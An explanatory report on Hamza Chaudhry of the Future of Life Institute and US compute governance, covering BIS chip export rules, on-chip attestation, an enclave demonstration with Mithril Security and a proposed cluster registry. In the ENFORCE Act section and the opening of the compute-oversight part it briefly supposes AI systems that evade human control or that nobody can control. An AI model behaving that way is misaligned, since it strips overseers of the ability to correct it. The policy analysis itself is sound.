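# Hamza Chaudhry on AI chip export controls and compute governance

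## Who Hamza Chaudhry is and which chip rules he has addressed

Hamza Chaudhry is AI and National Security Lead at the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a US nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from powerful technologies, especially artificial intelligence. According to his FLI staff profile, *Hamza Chaudhry*, he works in Washington, DC, and leads grantmaking and dealings with the federal government on AI and national security. This work covers weapons of mass destruction, cyber attacks, military uses of AI, including nuclear command and control, and "compute security", the part relevant to this report. He studied at the London School of Economics and holds a master's degree in public policy from Harvard. FLI dates from about 2014. It convened an early conference on AI safety in Puerto Rico in 2015, published the Asilomar AI principles in 2017 and organised a widely discussed open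 letter on AI development in 2023. Elon Musk funded its first research grants and was still an outside adviser in March 2025, according to *Recommendations for the U.S. AI Action Plan* (2025), a submission by Jason Van Beek, FLI's chief government affairs officer.

Compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run AI models, and compute governance means overseeing AI development by tracking or restricting access to compute. The United States has mostly done this through export controls on chips. Chaudhry has signed only a small amount of work on the subject, all of it comments to the agency that writes those controls. Readers need some knowledge of the chips, licences and rules to understand it.

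### Why chips, and why licences

Developers train a large AI model by running thousands of specialised chips together in a data centre for weeks or months. They measure the work in FLOP, each a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and the speed of a cluster of chips in FLOP per second. In *Implementing the Senate AI Roadmap* (2024), FLI's US Policy Team argued that training compute, the total FLOP used to train a model, was the best available predictor of the model's capabilities before testing. The team did not claim that this would remain true, and it warned that any single threshold could miss dangerous models as training methods became more efficient.

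Few companies design chips good enough for this, and the most important ones are American. GZERO Media (2024) named Nvidia, AMD and Intel, and attributed Washington's advantage to their US headquarters. Nvidia has its chips made in Taiwan, so US rules also have to cover goods that never pass through the United States. Feith (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee in June 2026 that Nvidia's leading chips were five to eight times as powerful as the best from Huawei, China's main contender, and that the gap could reach 17 times by 2027. He said Huawei's newest chip still trailed a chip Nvidia released in 2022. Feith supports export controls and credits them with much of this gap, though that is harder to establish than the gap itself. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that controls on chips and hardware alone will not stop China from developing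 advanced AI. The two positions are compatible, because a country can fall behind in chips and still build capable models.

An export licence is government permission to ship a controlled item to a given buyer or country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, is in charge of these licences. The law firm Locke Lord (2024) explains that BIS implements and enforces the Export Administration Regulations, which cover "dual-use" goods (those with both civilian and military uses).

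An exporter first looks up the item's classification number on the Commerce Control List. That number and the destination determine whether the sale needs a licence. If it does, BIS reviews the exporter's application under a policy announced in advance. Under a presumption of approval, the exporter can expect BIS to grant the licence unless something is wrong. Under a presumption of denial, the exporter can expect a refusal unless there is a special reason to approve the sale. Case-by-case review falls between the two. Much of the argument over chip exports is about which of these policies should apply to which countries.

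Export controls are a blunt tool because a licence officer sees only paperwork, and a chip can change hands several times after it leaves the country. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* argues that present oversight leaves little alternative to restricting sales to dozens of countries to prevent smuggling and misuse, at some cost to American firms. It proposes looser controls on chips with good security features, which is close to the idea that Chaudhry took up.

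### Security features in a chip

In *FLI Response to BIS*, a comment submitted in February 2024, Chaudhry and his co-author Landon Klein wrote that all the leading AI chips have some form of trusted platform module, a component that generates random numbers, holds encryption keys and helps to secure the rest of the machine. Some newer chips, including Nvidia's H100, also have a secure enclave, a protected part of the processor whose contents the machine's owner cannot read or change. Apple uses one in the iPhone to store fingerprint and face data, so that even someone with full control of the phone's ordinary software cannot copy them.

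Attestation is a signed statement by a chip about its identity or the software it is running. A typical exchange goes like this:

1. A checking server sends the chip a fresh random number.
2. The chip computes a short digital fingerprint of the software it has loaded, adds the random number and signs the result with a secret key that the manufacturer placed inside it.
3. The server checks the signature against the manufacturer's records and compares the fingerprint with that of the approved software.

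The random number prevents the owner from replaying an old answer. The whole scheme depends on the key staying secret, because anyone who extracts it can forge statements. The same kind of signed reply can also be used to verify the chip's location. A server at a known place times how long the reply takes to arrive and calculates roughly how far away the chip can be at most.

Firmware is the low-level software that starts a device and controls its basic functions. It matters for policy because a manufacturer can often change the firmware on chips it has already sold, whereas changing the circuits requires a new design. However, the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act*, which argues for location checks, accepts that checks in software or firmware alone are easier to fool than tamper-proof ones in the hardware, though it expects the hardware version to need much more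 research and development. FLI uses "hardware governance" and "on-chip governance" as umbrella terms for features in or on a chip that report or limit where and how someone uses it.

### The rules, 2022 to 2025

The present system began with a rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released on 7 October 2022 and published on 13 October in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) added two entries to the control list: 3A090 for certain high-performance chips and 4A090 for computers containing them. Exporters now needed a licence to send either to China, and most applications faced a presumption of denial. BIS cited China's military modernisation, including nuclear weapons development, and its use of AI for surveillance. The rule also extended US control over some goods made abroad and required Americans to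 get a licence before supporting the production of certain advanced chips in China.

This was an "interim final rule", which takes legal effect while the agency is still collecting comments on it. Companies disliked that, and BIS later answered that six months' notice would have let Chinese buyers stockpile the equipment and parts the rule was meant to deny them.

*Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised the 2022 chip controls and gave the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) response to criticism of them. It was published in the Federal Register on 25 October 2023 and took effect on 17 November. BIS had received 43 comments on the 2022 rule. One commenter complained that only a handful of specialists could understand it, and that other firms would either break it unknowingly or give up legitimate trade to be safe. BIS disagreed but simplified the technical definition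 of a controlled chip. A member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that foreign suppliers, some of them Chinese, would fill the gap left by American ones. BIS shared the concern about one-sided controls and said it meant to keep them as focused as it could.

In other respects the October 2023 rule reached further than the old one:

- Licence requirements for advanced chips now covered several whole groups of countries besides China, minus certain close partners.
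- For most of the added countries BIS adopted a presumption of approval. It kept the presumption of denial mainly for Macau and for Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China.
- The presumption of approval did not extend to buyers whose headquarters or ultimate parent company was in Macau or a D:5 country, so a Chinese firm could not get easier treatment by ordering through a subsidiary elsewhere.
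- BIS added a measure of performance density, roughly the processing power a chip packs into its area. Chaudhry and Klein welcomed this as a way to stop buyers from linking many weaker chips into a powerful system.

BIS also asked the public for technical solutions that might justify exempting some chips from the controls. FLI's February 2024 comment mainly answers that request.

Chaudhry and Klein's comment addresses the October 2023 rule, although they thank BIS for the chance to comment on the "October 7" interim final rule, which is BIS's own name for the 2022 rule. They give the title and abbreviation of the 2023 rule, and they discuss the density measure and BIS's replies to earlier comments, neither of which existed in 2022. The two rules are easy to confuse because they have nearly the same title and share a docket and a regulatory number. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023)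 had extended the deadline for comments from 18 December to 17 January 2024, but FLI's document is dated 21 February, five weeks after the new deadline. That may be the date FLI published it rather than the date it reached BIS.

The other Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule Chaudhry worked on was a proposed reporting requirement, not an export control. BIS published *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* on 11 September 2024, under President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. The rule would have required companies in the United States to report to the government on their most advanced models and largest computing clusters. FLI's reply is dated 11 October, the day comments were due.

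BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, the broadest of the export rules, on 13 January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. It would have required a licence for advanced chips worldwide and, for the first time, controlled the export of model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* describes the rule's three classes of country. Stated adversaries such as China, Russia, Iran and North Korea could get no chips, about 120 countries faced a cap on imports, and 18 allies, including Japan and the United Kingdom, were exempt.

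Accounts differ on when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) took effect, because the rule had two dates. Its Federal Register entry lists 13 January 2025 as the effective date, but under the bureau's guidance, exporters did not have to comply with most of the rule until 15 May, 120 days after publication.

They never had to, because on 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, and BIS said it would not enforce it in the meantime. The administration argued that the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with other countries, according to the law firm Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*. The announcement did not formally repeal the rule. According to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule*, BIS planned to complete the rescission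 with a Federal Register notice and to issue a replacement rule later, with no timetable for the replacement.

On 15 May, the day compliance would have begun, eight members of the House introduced the Chip Security Act, a bill to require location checks on exported AI chips, as Reuters reported in *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). It was still before Congress in April 2026. But after the bill was introduced, the administration issued a rule clearing the way for Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China. Former officials protested the decision in BusinessWorld's *Trump's greenlight for Nvidia AI chips to China draws fire from lawmakers*.

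### Four documents and their authors

FLI gave the US government its views on chips and computing clusters in four documents between February 2024 and March 2025. Chaudhry's role in these documents varies.

- The comment of 21 February 2024 on the October 2023 rule is by Chaudhry and Klein. Chaudhry, then FLI's US Policy Specialist, was also the contact for it.
- The paper of 17 June 2024, a long response to a Senate working group's plan for AI legislation, covers export controls in one of its sections. Its author is the US Policy Team, with no individual named.
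- The comment of 11 October 2024 on the proposed reporting rule exists in two versions that disagree. The cover of the PDF, the Future of Life Institute's *Request for Comment on BIS Rule for Establishment of Reporting Requirements* (2024), names the US Policy Team, with Chaudhry as point of contact. The web version, *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements* (2024), lists Chaudhry alone as author. The cover is the safer guide, since it belongs to the document as FLI laid it out for BIS, and the text speaks for the institute throughout.
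- The submission of 14 March 2025 to the White House, on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, is Van Beek's. He came to FLI after 20 years as an adviser to Senator John Thune.

Only the first of these plainly states Chaudhry's own views, which he shares with Klein. The October 2024 comment shows what he was willing to tell BIS on FLI's behalf. The other two are evidence of FLI's position but not of his.

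All four also predate the Chip Security Act, the H200 decision and the end of the Diffusion Rule. There is no known article, interview or quotation by Chaudhry from 2025 or 2026 on any of these, or on chip smuggling. His FLI profile lists CNN, the *Wall Street Journal* and *Politico* among the outlets that have featured his work, but does not identify the pieces or their subjects. Statements by FLI colleagues such as James Petrie can't be taken as Chaudhry's views.

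## The February 2024 case for controls built into chips

Chaudhry and Klein answered BIS's request for technical solutions by recommending a pilot programme in which security features inside the chip would perform some of the functions that licences perform now. At first these features would supplement export controls and rely heavily on them. They wrote that on-chip mechanisms could in principle eventually handle "the lion's share" of enforcement.

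### The three arguments

The first argument is about enforcement. The more goods and countries a control covers, the more officials have to police, and Chaudhry and Klein expected broad controls to leave serious gaps. They pointed to an informal trade in smuggled chips, which they thought would grow as BIS widened its rules. They gave no figures and did not explain why controls built into chips would leave fewer gaps. Presumably they would because a feature inside a chip, unlike a licence, stays with the chip through every resale.

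Their second argument is that export controls restrict buyers based on their identity, although the danger depends on how they use the chips. A ban on sales to China blocks hospitals as well as weapons laboratories, so American firms lose harmless sales. The ban also adds to tension between the two governments. Chaudhry and Klein suggested relaxing the restrictions for "demonstrably low-risk customers in China", which they expected to make US firms more competitive and so help keep the United States at the technological frontier.

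The third argument is practical. The leading chips already have the necessary security features, so manufacturers would not face serious redesign costs. Regulators could also use those features without opening a back channel into users' data. Chaudhry and Klein thought that, for both reasons, the affected companies and users would be less likely to resist the controls.

### What Nvidia's documents show

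The third argument is the easiest to check. Chaudhry and Klein said that Nvidia's H100 and A100 and Google's TPU have a trusted platform module. Nvidia's documents support this only loosely for the A100 and can't be used to verify it for Google's chip.

The A100 has what Nvidia calls a "root of trust", a small protected component that checks the software loaded after it. According to Nvidia's product brief for the 80-gigabyte A100 card (2022), this component checks at start-up that the firmware is genuine, protects firmware upgrades and blocks a return to older versions. Firmware attestation and the ability to revoke a compromised key require a second security chip, the CEC1712, which Nvidia fitted to only some of the cards.

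Because of a parts shortage, Nvidia announced in an undated customer notice, *Introduction of Alternate Ampere PCIe Products Without CEC*, that it would sell the A100 and five other products both with and without the second chip. It told customers that the built-in protection should be enough for most of them. Lenovo Press, the server maker's documentation site, also lists an A100 without firmware attestation. So an A100 can have "some form" of trusted module and still lack the function a regulator would most need. Chaudhry and Klein seem to have known that the basic modules were weak, because they asked BIS to consider requiring the more robust secure enclaves on advanced chips.

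The H100 fits their description much better. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes a root of trust on the chip, with an identity key fused into the silicon. Hopper is the chip family that includes the H100 and H200, and Blackwell is its successor. The features were new when Chaudhry and Klein wrote. Nvidia issued the early-access edition of the white paper in July 2023 and the general-access edition on 23 February 2024, two days after the date on FLI's comment.

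Several conditions limit what a regulator could do with these features. The protected mode works only with a compatible Intel or AMD processor, and someone has to turn it on. It covers at most eight GPUs (the processors that do the AI work) assigned to one virtual machine, while a large training run uses thousands. In the Hopper version, data sent directly between those GPUs is unencrypted.

The features exist, as Chaudhry and Klein said, but Nvidia did not design them to withstand sophisticated physical attacks, which is their most serious limit. Nertney and Mandakolathur put those attacks out of scope, though they include software attacks and basic physical ones, such as tapping the connection between processor and GPU. That scope is reasonable for a product meant to protect a customer's data from the company hosting it. An export control has to withstand attacks by the chip's owner, which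 may be a government laboratory with the chip in its possession and as much time as it wants.

Outsiders also have trouble checking these controls. Gu, Valdez and colleagues, who reconstructed how Nvidia's system works, call it proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect. That difficulty supports Chaudhry and Klein's recommendation that BIS work with chipmakers and technical experts to audit and improve hardware security.

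Their prediction of little resistance now looks wrong. In August 2025 Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, denied that the company's chips contained kill switches, spyware or backdoors. A Chinese regulator had earlier summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks, according to MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025). In his post for Nvidia, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, Reber also attacks proposals to require such controls. His main example is the Clipper Chip, a 1993 project of the US National Security Agency that combined strong encryption with government access to the keys. Researchers found flaws that could let others tamper with the chip, and its backdoor undermined users' confidence.

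Nvidia has an obvious commercial interest here, but the technical objection is good. If one key can disable many chips, anyone who steals the key can disable them too. The objection applies far more to remote off-switches than to attestation, which Nvidia itself sells. Chaudhry and Klein proposed both.

### The demonstration with Mithril Security

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) had worked with Mithril Security, a start-up that builds software for secure enclaves, to show that such controls were practical. FLI's *Exploration of secure hardware solutions for safe AI deployment* (2023) presents the result, which Chaudhry and Klein described to BIS three months later.

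The set-up has two parties. The owner has a valuable AI model and wants to lease it out. The borrower wants to run the model on its own premises, but the owner does not trust the borrower with the weights. Ordinarily the borrower could copy them without the owner's knowledge. Mithril Security's *Technical collaboration with the Future of Life Institute* explains how the demonstration prevents this:

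1. The owner ships the borrower a server whose Intel processor supports secure enclaves. It contains no model yet.
2. The owner starts a server of its own and sets a budget, the number of queries that the borrower's users may make.
3. The enclave contacts the owner's server and sends an attestation report. If the report proves that the enclave is genuine and has loaded the agreed code, the two machines settle on an encryption key that the borrower cannot extract.
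4. The owner sends the encrypted weights, which only the enclave can decrypt.
5. A user sends a query. The enclave checks with the owner's server that some of the budget remains, then runs the model and returns the answer. These checks double as usage reports, since they let the owner count the queries.
6. Once the budget runs out, the enclave asks for more, and the owner agrees or refuses.
7. To switch the model off, the owner shuts down its own server. The enclave can no longer get approval, so it refuses every further query.

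The off-switch design is clever because the owner doesn't have to get a shutdown command through to a hostile borrower's machine, and a borrower who cuts the network connection only turns the model off. It also supports the privacy claim, because the owner can count queries without reading them.

Chaudhry and Klein acknowledged the demonstration's limits. It ran on Intel CPUs, the general-purpose processors found in ordinary computers, was too slow to deploy as it stood, and needed protection against specific hardware attacks. They said a version for GPUs would work, since GPUs support the same kinds of security feature, but they had not built one. The demonstration used COVIDNet, a model that looks for signs of Covid-19 in chest X-rays and is tiny compared with a leading language model. Mithril has since stopped maintaining BlindAI, the software the demonstration was built on.

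A larger limitation for export controls is that the demonstration protects a model rather than the chips it runs on. A borrower who dislikes the owner's terms can wipe the server, load a different model and never contact the owner again. This does no harm when the United States leases a model to an ally, which is the use Chaudhry and Klein suggested, but it leaves a smuggled chip fully usable.

The February 2024 comment demonstrates a way to lease models, but only sketches ideas for later projects that would come closer to controlling chips. Hardware could require remote approval when it detected that it was part of a cluster above a certain size or connection speed. An authority could also allocate training compute in authorised amounts, with licences and monitoring for large runs.

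### Their verdict on the October 2023 rule

Chaudhry and Klein praised the rule's density limit and its tiered approach to advanced chips. They made four requests of BIS but did not ask it to withdraw the rule.

Chaudhry and Klein first asked for a formal role for civil society. Companies could reach BIS through its technical advisory committees and its annual report, but Chaudhry and Klein saw no equivalent for nonprofits beyond the occasional call for comments. They also asked BIS to make clear that the rule covered states likely to pass chip technology to allied or sponsored non-state groups, which might use it to pursue weapons of mass destruction. They wanted a separate section on China stating that friendly academic and corporate cooperation remained welcome. BIS had already tried to calm fears about this, but Chaudhry and Klein worried that any remaining doubt would deter harmless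 projects.

BIS had asked how to treat customers who rent computing power from a cloud provider to develop large dual-use models, and suggested thresholds based on a model's size, training compute or training data. In their last request, Chaudhry and Klein asked that BIS have explicit authority to change such thresholds over time, and they expected that it would mostly need to lower them. Better algorithms or a small but hazardous set of training data can make a model more dangerous without extra compute. They argued that models with openly available weights are riskier at any given size, because users can remove the safeguards and cheaply retrain the model for a harmful purpose.

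### Harmless and harmful use in China

The second of their three arguments has been the most contentious. It depends on whether someone can tell harmless Chinese uses of a chip from harmful ones, as does much of the policy.

People who oppose selling China any advanced chips can reply that the country's total supply matters far more than how any single chip is used. If a Chinese company buys 10,000 H200s and uses them, as it said it would, to improve its shopping recommendations, the 10,000 older chips that did the job before are free for anybody, including the army. A model trained for business can also be copied and adapted, and the low cost of retraining, which Chaudhry and Klein themselves point out, makes this easier. If the American lead in chips is as large as Feith told the Senate, even modest sales could help China a good deal.

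Supporters of wide chip sales argue that refusing to sell does lasting harm, because Chinese developers who can't buy American chips become Huawei's customers instead of keeping American suppliers in business. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, argued in a bureau press release that selling H200s under controlled conditions would strengthen the American "technology ecosystem".

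Chaudhry and Klein stood between these camps, and their position depends heavily on the word "demonstrably". They wrote that hardware governance focuses on applications rather than actors, but a "low-risk customer" is an actor. To judge by application, a regulator would need a chip that revealed what its owner was doing with it. The Mithril system counts queries, but the feature that makes it private also prevents it from distinguishing harmless queries from harmful ones. Cryptography might prove that a model came from particular code and data, as Chaudhry and Klein suggested, but someone would still have to judge whether that code and data were harmless.

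Size is much easier to measure than purpose, which is probably why their later plans centre on clusters and large training runs. A chip could run freely in a small group but need approval in a large one. This rule would cover the training of a leading model, but it would also cover plenty of ordinary business at large Chinese internet companies and miss surveillance or military work on a few hundred chips. The idea has promise as a way to slow the most capable Chinese models, though it does not address the argument about total supply.

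### The H20, the H200 and the January 2026 rule

US policy has since alternated between the camps' positions. Nvidia had designed a weaker chip, the H20, to fit under the October 2023 limits. In April 2025 the Trump administration required a licence to export it to China, and sales stopped. In July the administration said it would grant licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from the sales. Each decision blocked or allowed sales of the chip as a whole, without distinguishing harmless uses from harmful ones.

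The H200 is a much stronger chip. On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell it to China, and AMD a comparable chip, in exchange for a 25% fee to the government, according to JD Supra, a legal analysis site. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) carried out the decision in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January. For chips up to about the H200's level, it replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review. BIS expected about 100 more licence applications a year.

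To qualify, an exporter has to meet a long list of conditions. The main ones are:

- The chips are not for military, military-intelligence or weapons uses, and no barred party will get remote access to them.
- The buyer has procedures for screening its own customers. The exporter describes these to BIS, along with the buyer's physical security.
- BIS receives a list of intended cloud users who are based in, or whose parent company is based in, China, Russia, Iran or five other places.
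- A buyer that rents out the chips will not pass on model weights trained on them to undisclosed users without permission.
- Total processing power shipped to China and Macau in a given product stays at or below half of what US customers have received, and the sales do not delay American orders.
- An independent US laboratory tests a sample from each shipment before it leaves.

Some of this resembles what Chaudhry and Klein wanted. BIS now judges Chinese customers one at a time, which is the closest US policy has come to their idea of low-risk buyers. The conditions on military use and trained weights address what people do with the chips. The rule is also still tiered, since anything above the performance limits faces a presumption of denial.

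The means of proof are quite different, since the rule does not require a secure enclave, attestation or any other on-chip control. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) relies on certificates from the exporter, who relies on the buyer, and it reserves the right to check them by any method it chooses. The rule lists processing performance, memory and connection speeds, and memory capacity as the specifications for laboratory testing, although the BIS release describes the test as verifying "performance and security". The test confirms that the exporter is shipping the chip it described, but does not show how the chip is used after it arrives.

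BIS also issued the final rule without a public comment period, so civil society had less say than in 2023. The February 2024 comment contains nothing like the rule's limits meant to protect American supply, though the cap on China's share is relevant to the argument about total supply.

A system built on certificates depends on the people who check them. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three unnamed people who said Kessler pressed his staff to speed up H200 approvals. If that is right, it weakens the claim that the approved buyers are demonstrably low-risk. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Washington approved ten buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Alibaba and Tencent run large cloud businesses, so part of the risk comes from their customers, whom BIS knows only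 from a list.

### The position in late 2026

Beijing did more than Washington to hold back H200 sales to China. The first H200s reached ByteDance and Tencent in August 2026, under Chinese import licences granted case by case. James (2026) argued in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that they came too late for Nvidia, because Chinese-made chips had already taken the market. AsiaOne reported that by November several large internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each, while some 600,000 more sat in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large-scale imports.

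This complicates the case for selling widely. Chinese companies want the chips, but their government is willing to leave them in warehouses to reduce its dependence on American suppliers. Supporters of sales could answer that years of US controls taught Beijing to seek that independence, and events so far don't settle whether the controls or the policy came first. Nvidia still sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter to 25 October. In November Colette Kress, then its interim chief executive, said that it had stopped shipping them and had no current plans to resume. She didn't give a reason.

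On 15 November, BIS's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced a rule aimed at Chinese companies that use advanced chips remotely, through data centres in third countries, without importing them. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that chips now need a licence if a data centre uses them to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The firm classes this as an end-use control, but the rule applies because of the customer's nationality, whatever the customer does with the computing power. Chaudhry and Klein had criticised this kind of sorting by actor in 2024.

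## Proposals to oversee the computing power behind frontier AI

After February 2024, FLI asked the US government to go beyond better export controls. It wanted officials to know where every large group of AI chips is, including those that American companies run in the United States, and to be able to switch chips off in an emergency. One worry is that a developer will train a model that helps people build weapons, or that nobody can control, and that the government will find out only when the model is finished. Training a leading model takes so many chips that anyone who knows where the chips are has a fair idea of who could be building one.

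Computing power is easier to control than data and algorithms, which people can copy at almost no cost. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, sets out the usual case for regulating it. Officials can detect large training runs from their buildings and power use, deny chips to particular buyers and measure the computing done. Denying chips is practical because, as of 2023, fewer than two dozen factories worldwide could make them at the more advanced sizes. FLI's October 2024 comment adds that chips, unlike most strategic materials, run software, so a manufacturer can program them to report on their own use. The case for regulating compute weakens if China builds a competitive chip industry, which Ansari warns could happen before the more ambitious hardware is ready.

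### The June 2024 advice to Congress

In its June 2024 paper on the Senate's plan for AI legislation, the Future of Life Institute's US Policy Team urged Congress to pass the ENFORCE Act. Michael McCaul, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, had introduced the bill on 8 May. It would have let the President require licences for exporting certain AI systems or for work by Americans that supported those systems.

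In AGORA's archived copy of the *ENFORCE Act* (2024), the bill's interim definition covered systems whose abilities posed a serious risk to national security. Its examples were making weapons of mass destruction much easier to build, automating the discovery and use of software flaws, and evading human control. A system with such abilities counted even if its developer had added safeguards to block them. The Commerce Secretary would have had a year to write a final definition.

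McCaul told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that BIS lacked clear authority over AI systems and that his bill would not affect open-source models. FLI saw such an exemption as a loophole, since a company could avoid the licence by publishing its model's weights online for anyone in China to download. It asked Congress to treat the publication of a sufficiently dangerous model as an export. The ACLU (2024), a civil liberties organisation, and its allies instead warned the committee that the bill would let the Commerce Department effectively ban the online publication of AI systems, which would hamper research and raise free-speech concerns under the First Amendment. The original text supports their reading, since it has no exemption for open models and covers items outside existing controls, though the committee amended it before the vote.

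FLI also wanted Congress to require secure hardware for training advanced AI. The chips would have to protect users' privacy, verify their location and include a way to switch them off in an emergency. BIS would be able to license exports of high-end chips only if they had these features, and American companies would not be allowed to train advanced systems in the United States without them. This went much further than the pilot programme that Chaudhry and Klein had proposed four months earlier, and the paper does not show whether Chaudhry favoured the change.

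FLI suggested that a system count as advanced enough if it met any one of several thresholds. Its examples were 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute, 100 billion parameters (model weights), 2 trillion tokens (fragments of text) of training data, or a given score on a test of ability or risk. FLI also asked for a federal standard for counting compute, so that companies could not choose the method that gave the lowest figure.

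The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the ENFORCE Act by 43 votes to 3 on 22 May 2024, according to its *Chairman McCaul's ENFORCE Act Passes Out of Committee with Broad Bipartisan Support* (2024). As of that August, the legislative tracker LegiScan listed no later action in *US HB8315* (2024). The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

### The October 2024 plan for a cluster registry

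In September 2024, BIS proposed a rule that would have required a company to notify it each quarter if the company was carrying out a training run of more than 10²⁶ FLOP or planned to within six months (Federal Register, 2024). The same duty would have applied to acquiring a cluster with a theoretical maximum above 10²⁰ FLOP per second. BIS would then have sent questions about the company's training plans, security and safety tests, and the company would have had 30 days to answer.

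The Future of Life Institute's US Policy Team, with Chaudhry as its contact, proposed a registry of large clusters in the United States that would track individual GPUs. AI developers would report the hardware behind each large training run, and chipmakers would report large sales and who the buyers were. Data centres would report how many chips of each type they had and their total computing power, and promptly report any big additions. BIS would have relied on what companies chose to report, but it could compare the three sets of reports and look for chips missing from one of them.

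FLI also wanted cloud companies to verify the identity of large American customers and ask how they planned to use the computing power. BIS had already proposed identity checks for foreign customers. FLI expected the biggest AI companies to sell their current chips as soon as Nvidia's next generation arrived, so it asked that they report large sales too.

A second check would come from the chips themselves, on a staged timetable:

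- **At first**, chip sellers would keep a register of where their chips were, based on regular reports from customers, and update it when chips changed owners.
- **Within one year**, sellers would have to confirm those locations by timing signed replies from the chips. FLI thought this would need at most a firmware update and some new software, and sellers that could not manage it could apply for an exemption.
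- **Also within one year**, chips subject to export controls would have to be able to sign messages, run only approved firmware and block a return to older versions.
- **Within two years**, those chips would need secure boot, which lets a device start only with authorised software. US servers with specialised AI chips would have to use it.
- **Also within two years**, export-controlled chips would have to support secure execution environments, such as secure enclaves, and US servers with AI chips would need enclaves to protect model weights.

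FLI acknowledged that the last three steps might exceed the powers the executive order gave BIS. The deadlines look reasonable for new chips, since the leading ones already had most of these features. Servers already in use are a harder problem, because any without an enclave in their chips would need new chips.

The comment's other three recommendations were about models. Companies would describe their safety and security measures every quarter and report unforeseen dangerous abilities within a week. They would also give BIS the raw results of red-teaming (attempts to draw out harmful behaviour), including outliers and anonymous profiles of the testers. Averages alone can hide the few experts who got dangerous help from a model. Finally, employees would have a confidential way to warn BIS directly.

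### How large a cluster should count

FLI adopted the executive order's definition of a large cluster but questioned its threshold in a footnote. The shortest possible training time is the total FLOP divided by the cluster's speed. At the registration threshold of 10²⁰ FLOP per second, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes 10⁶ seconds, or about 11.6 days. A company could therefore keep its cluster just under the threshold and still train a reportable model in under two weeks. The order set a lower reporting threshold of 10²³ FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences, which the same cluster could reach in about 17 minutes.

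FLI suggested that 10¹⁹ FLOP per second might be a better threshold. It chose this figure because it is the power of ten closest to the speed needed to finish a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in one quarter. A cluster of that speed would take about 116 days. An Nvidia H100 does roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at a precision commonly used for training, so the change would lower the threshold from about 100,000 of these chips to about 10,000.

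These times assume that every chip runs at its theoretical maximum throughout. In practice, chips wait for data and for one another, and some fail. A more realistic estimate is the ideal time divided by utilisation, the share of the theoretical maximum that the run achieves. The last column of the table uses 40% utilisation as an illustration.

| Cluster's maximum speed | Size of training run | Time at full speed | Time at 40% utilisation |
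|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ FLOP per second | 10²⁶ FLOP | 11.6 days | 29 days |
| 10¹⁹ FLOP per second | 10²⁶ FLOP | 116 days | 289 days |
| 10²⁰ FLOP per second | 10²⁵ FLOP | 28 hours | 69 hours |

At 40% utilisation, a company would need a cluster of about 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second to finish a 10²⁶ FLOP run in three months, which is about midway between the two thresholds on a logarithmic scale. FLI's lower figure is therefore more cautious than its footnote suggests. But the executive order's figure looks too high even at realistic speeds, especially for anyone who shares FLI's June 2024 view that scrutiny should begin at 10²⁵ FLOP.

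The order's definition also counted only machines in a single data centre, linked at more than 100 gigabits per second. BIS's draft dropped the single-site condition and raised the speed threshold to 300. FLI kept the order's wording, which would have let a company avoid registration by splitting a cluster between two buildings.

### Objections to the plan

Better algorithms weaken any compute threshold, as FLI had warned in June 2024. Ansari describes several ways around one. A company can train a large "teacher" model, never release it, and use it to train a smaller model that stays under the limit. It can adapt an existing model, typically with less than 1% of the original compute. It can also have a finished model use more computing power on each answer, which does not count toward a limit on training compute.

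FLI meant its several triggers to catch dangerous models that used little compute. A cluster registry is also harder to evade with these tricks than a limit on models, since a company still needs a large cluster to train the teacher model. The registry is much less effective once someone publishes a powerful open model that others can adapt on a few chips, which helps explain why FLI cared so much about that gap in the ENFORCE Act.

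Thresholds can also become too low. Ansari reports that the compute used to train leading models has doubled about every six months, so a fixed limit covers more companies every year. Chaudhry and Klein expected BIS mostly to lower its thresholds. If it only lowered them, it would eventually supervise many universities and ordinary businesses.

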